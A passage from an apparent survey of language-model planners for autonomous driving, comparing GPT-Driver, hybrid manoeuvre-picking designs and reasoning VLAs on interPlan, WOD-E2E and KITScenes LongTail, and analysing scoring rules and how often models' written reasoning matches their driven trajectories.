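Under the stricter convention, GPT-Driver had a lower mean error than UniAD (0.84 m against 1.03 m) but a higher collision rate (0.44% against 0.31%). Mao and colleagues call the collision rates comparable and note that rival planners, unlike GPT-Driver, adjust their plans afterwards to avoid collisions.

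The GPT-Driver paper's evidence for generalization comes from a separate experiment, in which both planners were trained on only part of the training scenes and tested on the full validation set.

| Share of training scenes | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, L2 error | 5.37 m | 1.80 m | 1.42 m | 1.03 m |
| GPT-Driver, L2 error | 1.89 m | 1.20 m | 1.01 m | 0.84 m |
| UniAD, collision rate | 6.86% | 1.31% | 0.49% | 0.31% |
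| GPT-Driver, collision rate | 1.24% | 0.95% | 0.75% | 0.44% |

One percent of 700 scenes is seven scenes, or a little over two minutes of driving, so GPT-Driver clearly learns from less data than UniAD. With half the data or more, UniAD has the lower collision rate. "Generalization" here means performing well on the ordinary validation scenes after training on few examples, and the experiment does not test rare scenes separately. A simpler explanation than common sense for GPT-Driver's advantage at 1% is that the prompt already contains the car's speed and past path, which a model can learn to extend from few examples. Mao and colleagues left closed-loop testing to future work.

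### How interPlan makes ordinary scenes rare

interPlan builds on the nuPlan dataset and its closed-loop simulator. By the count of Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ASSIST*, nuPlan contains 1,200 hours of driving, over 200 times as much as nuScenes. A simulation starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds. The planner gets the map and the labelled position of every object, so its errors are errors of planning rather than of perception. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the ego vehicle.

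The reacting vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research that also serves as a simple planner:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, a is its maximum acceleration, and δ sets how gradually it approaches the target speed. The gap to the vehicle in front is s, and s\* is the gap the car should keep, which grows with its speed from a minimum of s₀. With a minimum of 1 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car following another at a steady 10 m/s should keep a gap of 16 m. Behind a parked van, the car slows to a stop s₀ from the bumper, where the bracket equals zero, and stays there permanently.

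PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, extends this rule. It combines five target speeds with three lane positions (the centre and 1 m to either side), simulates all 15 combinations and drives the best one (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, *Mosaic*, 2026). It can't change lanes, yet it scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues took this as a sign that nuPlan mostly tests basic driving.

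They first searched the existing scenes for hard ones and found 51 in Val14 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of these were faulty simulations, such as a car that started off the road, and eight contained unrealistic behaviour by other vehicles. Another 13 were basic failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions, six with pedestrians and four at merges, and simulator quirks caused many of the ten.

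Hallgarten and colleagues therefore edited recorded scenes by hand or with simple rules to make ten scenarios of each of eight types. For the obstacle types, they added traffic cones, parked vehicles or crashed cars. The crashed cars overlap, which almost never happens in recorded data, and a planner has to work out that they will not drive off. Jaywalkers step out as the ego vehicle approaches, at places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them. In the three lane-change types, a new destination forces the ego vehicle to change lanes in light, medium or dense traffic. Some surrounding drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others only once it has fully merged.

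The score for a scenario is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speeding, comfort and the share of required lane changes completed. Serious failures, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, reduce the score to zero. In an addition to nuPlan's rules, failing to get past the obstacle also reduces it to zero, so a planner that stops behind a crash and waits gets no points. Missing required lane changes lowers only one part of the average.

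### Scores by scenario type

Hallgarten and colleagues adapted GPT-Driver by lengthening the trajectory to 8 seconds, adding the route to the prompt and fine-tuning three language models on 600 unedited nuPlan scenes. The other learned planners had also trained only on unedited scenes. The hybrid rows at the bottom of the table show results for the group's second design, in which the language model only picks the manoeuvre.

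| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Roadworks | Accident | Jaywalker | Nudge past parked car | Overtake via oncoming lane | Lane change, light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 44 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
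| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 29 | 29 | 26 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| IDM + MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 21 | 70 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| GPT-Driver version, Llama-7B | – | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 64 | 37 |
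| GPT-Driver version, Llama-13B | – | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 64 | 38 |
| GPT-Driver version, GPT-3.5 | – | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 41 | 69 |
| Hybrid, Llama-7B | – | 53 | 27 | 20 | 48 | 93 | 28 | 81 | 48 | 80 |
| Hybrid, Llama-13B | – | 48 | 36 | 10 | 48 | 82 | 19 | 71 | 40 | 77 |
| Hybrid, GPT-3.5 | – | 40 | 52 | 0 | 48 | 25 | 9 | 76 | 34 | 69 |

The lane-change columns overstate the performance of planners that don't change lanes. IDM and PDM-Closed never reached the required lane, yet they scored 61 and 62 for driving smoothly in the wrong lane. The GPT-3.5 version of GPT-Driver never reached it either, and all of its 22 points come from these columns. Across the other five scenario types, PDM-Closed averages 30, IDM 13 and the GPT-Driver versions zero. Hallgarten and colleagues report that the GPT-Driver versions just planned a straight line at varying speeds.

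The rule-based planners beat the learned ones overall, although they have weaknesses of their own. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM on jaywalkers because it looks only 2 seconds ahead. In two scenarios this left it too little time to avoid a collision, and in a third it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed. Planners also scored a few points by luck. For example, PDM-Open, which ignores other vehicles, got past one parked car because it failed to follow a bend.

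Rule-based planners may also lead partly because the simulated traffic uses IDM or variants of it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's reactive vehicles with more realistic ones and found that learned planners improved, while rule-based planners did not keep their advantage.

### Rare scenes or weak driving?

GPT-Driver scored well on nuScenes but only 22 on interPlan, a drop that does not by itself show a failure to generalize. Hallgarten and colleagues give no Val14 score for their GPT-Driver versions, so there is no closed-loop result on ordinary scenes to compare with. Two other experiments from 2024 suggest that such planners also drove badly on ordinary roads.

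Sharan and colleagues asked GPT-3 for an 8-second trajectory at every step, without fine-tuning it. On 140 ordinary scenes from Val14, GPT-3 scored 18 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 22 when they reacted to its driving.

The other, *Instruct Large Language Models to Drive like Humans* by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), is a fairer test because its planner, InstructDriver, had far more training. InstructDriver is a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on a million nuPlan scenarios. Its prompt includes instructions to avoid collisions and obey traffic lights, and the model writes a four-step reasoning trace before planning. The table gives its scores on a random set of nuPlan scenes and a hard set. PlanTF is a learned planner without a language model.

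| Planner | Random: open loop | Random: replayed traffic | Random: reacting traffic | Hard: open loop | Hard: replayed traffic | Hard: reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructDriver | 85 | 70 | 67 | 81 | 57 | 53 |
| PlanTF | 87 | 86 | 81 | 83 | 73 | 62 |
| PDM-Closed | 46 | 90 | 92 | 26 | 65 | 75 |
| IDM | 34 | 70 | 72 | 20 | 56 | 62 |

InstructDriver has the second-best open-loop scores among the planners Zhang and colleagues list, but in closed loop it does no better than IDM, which is a single formula. PDM-Closed does poorly in open loop and well in closed loop. An open-loop score like GPT-Driver's on nuScenes is therefore weak evidence of how the planner would have driven, even on familiar roads. The interPlan result is good evidence that GPT-Driver's design couldn't handle rare scenes, but it does little to show that it failed because they were rare.

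Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of their design separately, in smaller experiments with lower scores. Writing out the full reasoning trace raised the open-loop score from 67.7 to 69.5, but lowered the closed-loop score from 40.8 to 36.7 with replayed traffic and left it almost unchanged with reacting traffic. When they added the previous plan to the prompt, the open-loop score fell from 59.9 to 6.4. They concluded that the model had learned to copy the old plan and ignore its surroundings. Correcting the labels of misclassified objects, such as pedestrians listed as "unknown", raised the closed-loop score with replayed traffic from 38.5 to 45.1.

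### Letting the language model pick the manoeuvre

In the hybrid design, the language model reads a description of the scene once a second and picks an option from a list: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. A program first removes impossible options, such as merging into a lane that doesn't exist. Each option stands for a lane centre line and a sideways offset, and PDM-Closed then plans around that line ten times a second. Hallgarten and colleagues didn't fine-tune the language model for this, partly because nearly every ordinary scene would have had the label "follow the current lane".

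With Llama-7B, the hybrid scored 53, against 42 for PDM-Closed alone. It gained about 20 points each on accidents, nudging and overtaking, and slightly less in light and dense traffic, but lost 14 in medium traffic. PDM-Closed still handled the braking in the hybrid, and jaywalker scores stayed at 48 with every language model, the same as for PDM-Closed alone.

One clear reason for the improvement is that the hybrid can make manoeuvres that PDM-Closed can't. It reached the required lane in 43% of the lane-change scenarios, compared with 0% for PDM-Closed, but collided in 13% of them. It is much less clear that the language model chose well. Hallgarten and colleagues saw it switch back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck, and its decisions often contradicted its own analysis of the scene. MOBIL, a simple rule for deciding when to change lanes, reached the required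 lane more often (52%) but also collided more often (20%).

The choice of language model changed the score by more than the hybrid's lead. The three versions scored 53, 48 and 40, with the smallest model scoring highest and GPT-3.5 below PDM-Closed. I wouldn't read much into the order of the three, because each scenario type has only ten scenarios and a single success or failure can move its score by 10 points. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models are now outdated, so their scores don't measure what current models could do on interPlan.

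Sharan and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary scenes. They ran PDM-Closed by default and used GPT-3 only when PDM-Closed's plan had a low predicted score. In one version, GPT-3 generated a trajectory. In the other, it adjusted PDM-Closed's settings, such as the target speed and the gap to the car in front.

| Val14 | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.5 | 91.8 |
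| GPT-3 writes the trajectory | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3 adjusts the settings | 93.1 | 92.2 |

Adjusting the settings raises the score by about half a point, but with GPT-4 and a single query per step, the score with reacting traffic was 91.1, lower than PDM-Closed alone. Without a language model, PDM-Closed's score fell to 77.8 when it chose from 8,505 combinations of settings instead of 15. This is probably because its forecast assumes that everyone else keeps a constant speed, and with so many candidates it often picks one that looks good only under that assumption. So a language model can be useful for narrowing the options, at least where the planner's own forecast is unreliable.

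Later work suggests that language models are less essential on interPlan. Mosaic, built by Le Large and colleagues, checks plans from PDM-Closed and a learned planner for collisions and drives the better one. It contains no language model and scored 54, compared with 41 for PDM-Closed and 44 for the learned planner. In *RAD-LAD* (2026), Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues enabled a rule-based planner to change lanes and search for a new route at every step. It beat PDM-Closed by a wide margin on interPlan, and they concluded that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks is "geometric rather than semantic". They still expect language models to help in truly ambiguous traffic, and combine their rule-based planner with one.

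interPlan itself remains in use. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports results on it, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used its editing tools to build a further set of rare scenarios.

### The hybrid idea in 2025 and 2026

*LiloDriver* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps PDM-Closed as the planner and adds a memory of past scenes. It groups similar scenes and searches for the best PDM-Closed settings for each group. A Llama model then reads a description of the new scene, along with examples from memory, and picks the settings of one group. On nuPlan's hard set with replayed traffic, LiloDriver scored 72.1, against 65.1 for PDM-Closed and 72.7 for PlanTF. Without the language model it still scored 69.2, about 3 points lower.

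The memory needs only about ten examples of a new kind of scene. After Yao and colleagues added examples of four rare kinds, the score rose from 57.0 to 64.5 for lane changes and from 44.4 to 47.5 for driving through pickup zones. This way of adapting to rare scenes takes little data, but it only helps after someone has recorded a few of them.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both halves of the hybrid with models that read camera images. A VLM is trained to write a reasoning trace and a detailed instruction, such as slowing down quickly while steering slightly to the right, and a VLA turns the instruction into a trajectory. Free text can express far more than a list of five manoeuvres, but the VLA has to learn to follow it, whereas PDM-Closed follows any centre line it is given.

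On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 scenarios in CARLA, SteerVLA scored 90.7. SimLingo, a single VLA on which Gao and colleagues based SteerVLA's second model, scored 85.9. Splitting the planner in two accounted for 2.9 points of the difference, and more detailed training labels accounted for the other 1.9. On 11 scenarios that Gao and colleagues selected as long-tail, including accidents and construction sites, the lead grew to 8.0 points. These scenarios are rare on real roads but may have been in the planner's training data, so the larger lead isn't direct evidence of OOD robustness.

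Decision speed is still a problem for the design. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to make each decision on one NVIDIA L40 GPU, and the simulator pauses until it finishes. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 25 m in that time.

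## Rare events recorded on real roads: WOD-E2E and KITScenes LongTail

Hallgarten and colleagues edited interPlan's crashes and jaywalkers into ordinary recordings, and the simulator told each planner where every object was. Two newer datasets contain rare events that cars filmed on real roads, so a planner also has to recognise the hazard in the images. Waymo released the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E) in 2025, and researchers led by a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published KITScenes LongTail in 2026. Each dataset has a score that accepts more than one good response to a situation. The best planners on both contain a language model, but it is much less clear that they score well because of the reasoning they write.

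### How Waymo found its rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras that together cover all directions. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but the segment count and length imply about 22. The split is 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

Xu and colleagues could search Waymo's driving logs with rules because software had already labelled the objects, lanes and likely movements in them. They sorted the results into 11 categories, including construction sites, cut-ins, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles. For a category called Spotlight, they used Google's Gemini model to search for scenes with particular rare objects.

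In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles, or roughly one in 3,100. Waymo's task description, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as 0.003%, but the mileage figures support 0.03%. By comparison, all of nuScenes covers only about 55 miles.

These events are rare on the road, but they aren't necessarily OOD for the planners tested on them. Most entrants train on the 2,037 training segments, which come from the same search and categories as the test set. Part of the test set is less familiar because it comes from several cities that are absent from the training data.

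Raters also mark a critical moment in each segment, where the planner has to start planning. They choose the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. The planner receives the last 4 seconds of the car's motion, so its inputs may already contain the start of the correct response. This resembles the leak in nuScenes, where the ego status included the human driver's braking. A planner without camera input would show how much of the response can be predicted from past motion alone, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one in their experiments.

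### The Rater Feedback Score

For each critical moment, a prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories of 5 seconds, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Raters choose three, including at least one that they consider good driving, and grade each from 0 to 10. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more for severe faults, because a trajectory with a single safety fault would otherwise keep 8 points.

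The planner earns points by staying close to one of the three graded trajectories. Each has a rectangular trust region around it at 3 seconds and another at 5 seconds. At 11 m/s or more, the tolerance at 3 seconds is 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise, and at 5 seconds it is 1.8 m and 7.2 m. It shrinks at lower speeds, to half that size below 1.4 m/s. Waymo explains the generous lengthwise tolerance by the difficulty of judging depth from cameras. The score against one graded trajectory is

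score = r × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here r is the raters' grade, and d is the larger of the planner's sideways and lengthwise deviations, each divided by its tolerance. A plan inside the trust region gets the full grade, and a plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. Xu and colleagues take the best score among the three trajectories, average the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raise any score below 4 to 4. The leaderboard then averages the scores over the 11 categories.

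The Rater Feedback Score can rank plans in the opposite order from L2 error. Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and raters give 10 points for passing 2.5 m to the left of it, 9 for passing 2.5 m to the right, and a low grade for an emergency stop. If the human driver passed on the left, a plan that passes on the right is off by 5 m, while a plan that drives over the mattress is off by only 2.5 m. The Rater Feedback Score is 9 for passing on the right and 4 for driving over the mattress.

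Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between L2 error and Rater Feedback Score among 19 leaderboard entries. WayNet had one of the lowest L2 errors but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most other entries, while HMVLM, which contains a language model, showed the opposite pattern.

Xu and colleagues also compared the score with closed-loop driving, in the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026). They made the ego vehicle follow the graded trajectories in a simulator while other road users reacted to it. The trajectory with the highest grade was also the best by the simulator's measures in 82% of cases, while the trajectory with the lowest L2 error was the best in 51%. This is good evidence that the raters' grades are sensible. It is weaker evidence about plans that fall between the graded trajectories, where a planner's own output often lies.

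The tolerance and the minimum of 4 both reduce the penalty for collisions. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a pedestrian standing 15 m ahead. If the raters gave 10 points for stopping after 12.5 m, the tolerance at 3 seconds is 3.8 m. A plan that stops after 15.5 m hits the pedestrian at about 1.8 m/s and still scores 10. A plan that doesn't brake at all scores 4, the same as a harmless turn into the wrong street. If a planner averages 8 points but drives into the hazard in one scene out of 20, those collisions lower its average by only 0.2.

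### How LLM-based planners have scored

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open. The table shows published results on the hidden test set. Most come from *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also presents two planners of its own. Waymo measures L2 error as the average distance, over 5 seconds, from the trajectory that raters graded highest.

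| Planner | VLA | Rater Feedback Score | Spotlight scenes only | L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 | 6.670 | 2.81 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 | 6.944 | 2.96 m |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.737 | 6.727 | 3.07 m |
| FROST-Drive | No | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.57 m |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 | 6.893 | 2.74 m |
| RAP | No | 8.043 | 7.204 | 2.65 m |
| DriveMA, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.62 m |
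| DriveMA, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 8.079 | 7.169 | 2.67 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.135 | – | – |

Planners with a language model have the best scores, but RAP, which has none, is only 0.036 points behind the larger DriveMA. *GGDriver* (2026) gives the score's effective range as 4 to 10, so the gap is 0.6% of that. If scores for individual scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 1,505 scenes would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the gap. The Spotlight column is more relevant to the case for web pretraining, because general knowledge should help most with the rare objects in those scenes. RAP comes second there, ahead of the larger DriveMA and 0.31 points ahead of Poutine.

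Training directly on the Rater Feedback Score explains part of the progress. Poutine and AutoVLA both use reinforcement learning, but Poutine's reward is this score, while AutoVLA's is based on L2 error. On the 479 graded validation frames, DriveMA scored 7.893 after imitation learning and 8.060 after reinforcement learning with a reward that includes the Rater Feedback Score. Among the methods compared in *NativeDrive* (2026), NativeDrive itself has the best result without reinforcement learning, at 7.86.

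Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps language models benefit from other driving datasets. AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine all write reasoning traces before planning. HMVLM trained only on WOD-E2E and beat AutoVLA, which also trained on nuPlan and nuScenes. NoRD is built on the same Qwen2.5 family but writes no reasoning. It also beat AutoVLA, scoring 7.709 in the survey by Yang and colleagues. These planners differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, but their scores give little support to the suggestion.

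The last row of the table is the best evidence from WOD-E2E about unfamiliar data. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, used Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, without retraining it on Waymo's images. They converted the images to the camera geometry it requires and adjusted its plans to the dimensions of Waymo's car. Before any other change, it scored 8.236 on 358 graded validation frames. Validation scores tend to be a little higher than test scores (NativeDrive's are 7.95 and 7.86), so this figure doesn't belong in the table. Still, a planner trained with different cameras on a different car did about as well as the best planners trained on Waymo's own rare events. The cameras and car were new to Alpamayo, but NVIDIA's training recordings may contain many similar events.

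Seo and Joa then adjusted how strongly the reasoning trace affects the plan. Alpamayo's second network refines a trajectory in ten steps. At each step, they computed the refinement once with the trace and once without it, and used a weight w to combine the two:

refinement = without trace + w × (with trace − without trace)

The original model has w = 1. A fixed weight of 0.75 barely changed the score, at 8.241, while doubling the influence of the trace lowered it to 7.973. A small controller, trained on 120 other graded frames to choose a new weight at every step, reached 8.303 on the validation frames and 8.135 on the hidden test set. These results show that the trace can change the plan, but following it more closely isn't always better.

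### KITScenes LongTail and the multi-maneuver score

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, built KITScenes LongTail from two years of driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It has 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds, or 2.5 hours in total, each with video from six cameras. The planner gets the first 4 seconds and has to plan the next 5. Each scenario has a written instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and in some, traffic or an obstacle makes the instruction impossible to follow.

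The scenarios in KITScenes LongTail include accidents, road closures, a climate protest, construction sites, heavy rain and snow. Others are routine for many drivers but rare in nuScenes, which Wagner and colleagues used as their reference for ordinary driving. nuScenes is mostly in daylight and its top speed is around 60 km/h, so night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h count as long-tail. A high score on KITScenes therefore partly reflects how well a planner handles motorways and darkness. The dataset also deliberately includes some ordinary intersections to test whether planners follow instructions.

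The multi-maneuver score, like Waymo's, compares a plan with several reference trajectories. Each scenario has three, taken from the five categories in the table. Wagner and colleagues created the "wrong speed" trajectories by making the expert's drive 20% faster or slower, and drew those for the other categories by hand. In the first three categories, a plan loses a point if it is much jerkier than its reference, and another if it winds noticeably more.

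| Closest reference trajectory | No comfort penalty | One penalty | Two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong speed | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Neglects the instruction | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No match | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The similarity s is 1 if the plan is within a speed-dependent tolerance of a reference, and it falls steadily to 0 at twice the tolerance. For the first three categories, the score is s times the value in the table, but never less than the "no match" value. In one example, a car turns left as instructed but too slowly. Its similarity to the "wrong speed" reference is 0.75, so it scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan scores 0 if it is closest to a crash reference, with a similarity of at least 0.4, or if it doesn't continue the car's current motion.

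To check the multi-maneuver score against closed-loop driving, Wagner and colleagues recorded the SimLingo planner on Bench2Drive, selected key frames and labelled references for them. The multi-maneuver score had a correlation of 0.59 with Bench2Drive's driving score, compared with −0.45 for L2 error, which should fall as driving improves. Based on the squared correlations, the multi-maneuver score accounts for about 35% of the variation in the driving score and L2 error for about 20%. The multi-maneuver score is an improvement over L2 error, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and all of the drives came from one planner.

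The score has a weakness similar to the floor in Waymo's. Many scenarios have only three references, which can't cover every likely crash. If these show the expert's driving, driving at the wrong speed and ignoring an instruction, a plan that hits a parked car can match none of them and still get 3.5 points, almost as many as a safe plan that takes the wrong turn.

### Which planners do best without extra training

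Wagner and colleagues ran published planners on the 400 test scenarios without training any of them on KITScenes. DMAD, like UniAD, has no language model, and Epona plans by predicting future images. The other four planners can generate reasoning traces.

| Planner | Mean multi-maneuver score | Median score | Mean L2 error | Median L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m | 6.79 m |
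| DMAD | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m | 5.51 m |
| Epona | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m | 12.57 m |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m | 7.92 m |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m | 2.72 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m | 2.67 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m | 1.91 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning planners generalize better to the long tail, and their results are the best evidence so far for that view. The roads, cameras and events were new to all seven planners, and three of the four reasoning planners beat all three non-reasoning planners on both measures. The fourth, AutoVLA, scores below UniAD and has the largest mean error of the seven.

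AutoVLA's mean error is almost three times its median, so a minority of very bad plans must account for much of the mean. High speed may cause these bad plans. If AutoVLA's set of typical moves comes mostly from city driving, it may not contain the long steps a car makes at over 100 km/h. Wagner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Even the best planner scores poorly in absolute terms. Wagner and colleagues infer that the typical plan from the reasoning models is safe but ignores the driving instruction, because the models' mean scores are close to the 4 points given for neglecting an instruction. The medians suggest a less favourable reading, since five of the seven are exactly 3.50, the score for a plan that matches no reference, and such a plan could be safe or unsafe.

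The comparison also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training data. UniAD was trained on the few hours of driving in nuScenes, where plans usually cover 3 seconds instead of the 5 that KITScenes requires, while the Alpamayo models were trained mainly on NVIDIA's own recordings. The experiment doesn't include a planner that has no language model but was trained on the same recordings as Alpamayo, which would be a much better baseline than UniAD.

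Six general-purpose and robotics models had no built-in way to output a trajectory, so they had to write the coordinates as text. They received one front-facing image, the car's past path and the instruction. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 scored 4.40, Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.18 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05, all higher than UniAD, which had every camera. General models have clearly improved at this since GPT-3.5. Part of their score may still come from extending the past path, a shortcut that worked well on nuScenes. Wagner and colleagues give no score for a planner that continues at its current speed, which would show how large that part is.

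### Comparing the written plan with the driven one

A reasoning trace helps us understand a planner only if the planner's trajectory matches it. In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but its trajectory continues straight at the same speed.

They measured such contradictions by comparing four stated actions per scenario with the executed ones: steering and acceleration in the first 3 seconds, and both again in the last 2. Each action has five possible values, such as "steer slightly to the left" or "decelerate strongly". They classified the executed actions using fixed thresholds. Below 60 km/h, for example, an average acceleration of up to 0.6 m/s² in either direction counts as keeping the current speed. For the stated actions, a small language model converts the relevant text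 into a vector, and the classifier picks the action whose reference vector is closest. A scenario is fully coherent if all four stated actions match the executed ones.

Wagner and colleagues then used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the stated actions directly into trajectories. Each command becomes a fixed acceleration or sideways shift, so "accelerate slightly" at low speed becomes about 1 m/s². The win rate in the table is the share of scenarios, excluding ties, in which the resulting trajectory scored higher than the planner's own.

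| Model | Fully coherent | Score of its own trajectory | Score of its stated actions | Win rate of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
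| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

Full coherence ranges from 3% to 50%, and the general-purpose models scored similarly (21% to 42%) when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese. Full coherence is strict, since a single mismatch among four actions fails it. OneVL matches on 77% of individual actions and Alpamayo 2 on 56%. Coherence also has little to do with driving well, since Alpamayo 2 has the best trajectories but the second-lowest coherence.

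Driving the models' stated actions raised the scores of eight of the ten. Wagner and colleagues describe these eight as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", meaning that the model chooses a sensible action but fails to turn it into coordinates. This fits the interPlan results, where language models were better at choosing a manoeuvre than at writing a trajectory. But GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.05, less than the variation between its runs. Molmo2-ER, a small model that often copied the car's past path as its plan, gained the most.

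The comparison also favours the stated actions somewhat. Wagner and colleagues tuned the conversion from commands to motion on 500 KITScenes training scenarios, while the models produced trajectories without such tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from smoother, better-calibrated motion rather than better decisions.

The two Alpamayo models' stated actions scored 0.39 and 0.37 points lower than their planned trajectories. Both models have a trained trajectory generator, which can set speeds and curves much more finely than four commands can. Even the human expert's actions score only 5.93 out of 10 when converted into these commands. Departing from the stated actions therefore often gives the Alpamayo models a better trajectory, but it makes their traces a poor guide to what the car will do.

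Some of the incoherence may come from how the classifier reads the text. It was right about 95% of the time on short test paraphrases such as "speed up a little". The general-purpose models had to state all four actions in set phrases, so their text should be about as easy to classify. The four driving models wrote traces in their usual style and were not asked to name the actions. A trace might say only that the car should slow for a cyclist, and the classifier would still have to choose a steering action for the last 2 seconds. To check for borderline readings, Wagner and colleagues also accepted the classifier's second choice. This raised the match rate by only 1 to 5 points for the six general-purpose and robotics models, but by 10 or 11 points for AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models. Their very low coherence is therefore the least certain part of the result.

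Training can remove most such contradictions, at least for simple actions. DriveMA first writes a single action for the whole 5 seconds, such as accelerating or turning right, and then a trajectory. In one case, while stopped at a green light, it wrote that it would accelerate but planned to stay almost still, apparently continuing its recent motion. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded only trajectory quality, the action and the trajectory agreed in 88.5% of cases. An extra reward for agreement raised this to 98.8%. The overall Rater Feedback Score rose slightly, from 8.009 to 8.052, but the score on Spotlight scenes fell from 7.146 to 7.029, so greater agreement did not clearly improve the planner's handling of rare events.

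### Planning without the reasoning

If the planners' advantage on KITScenes came from their reasoning, removing that reasoning should worsen their performance. Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning trace from the Alpamayo models' trajectory generator and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating their reasoning.

| Planner | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
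| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Three of the four improved slightly, and most of the changes are close to the variation between runs. Without its trace, Alpamayo 1.5 still scores 1.5 points more than UniAD, so the text it writes before each plan isn't what makes it generalize better. The cause could still be its training data, its pretraining on the web, or having learned to produce such text.

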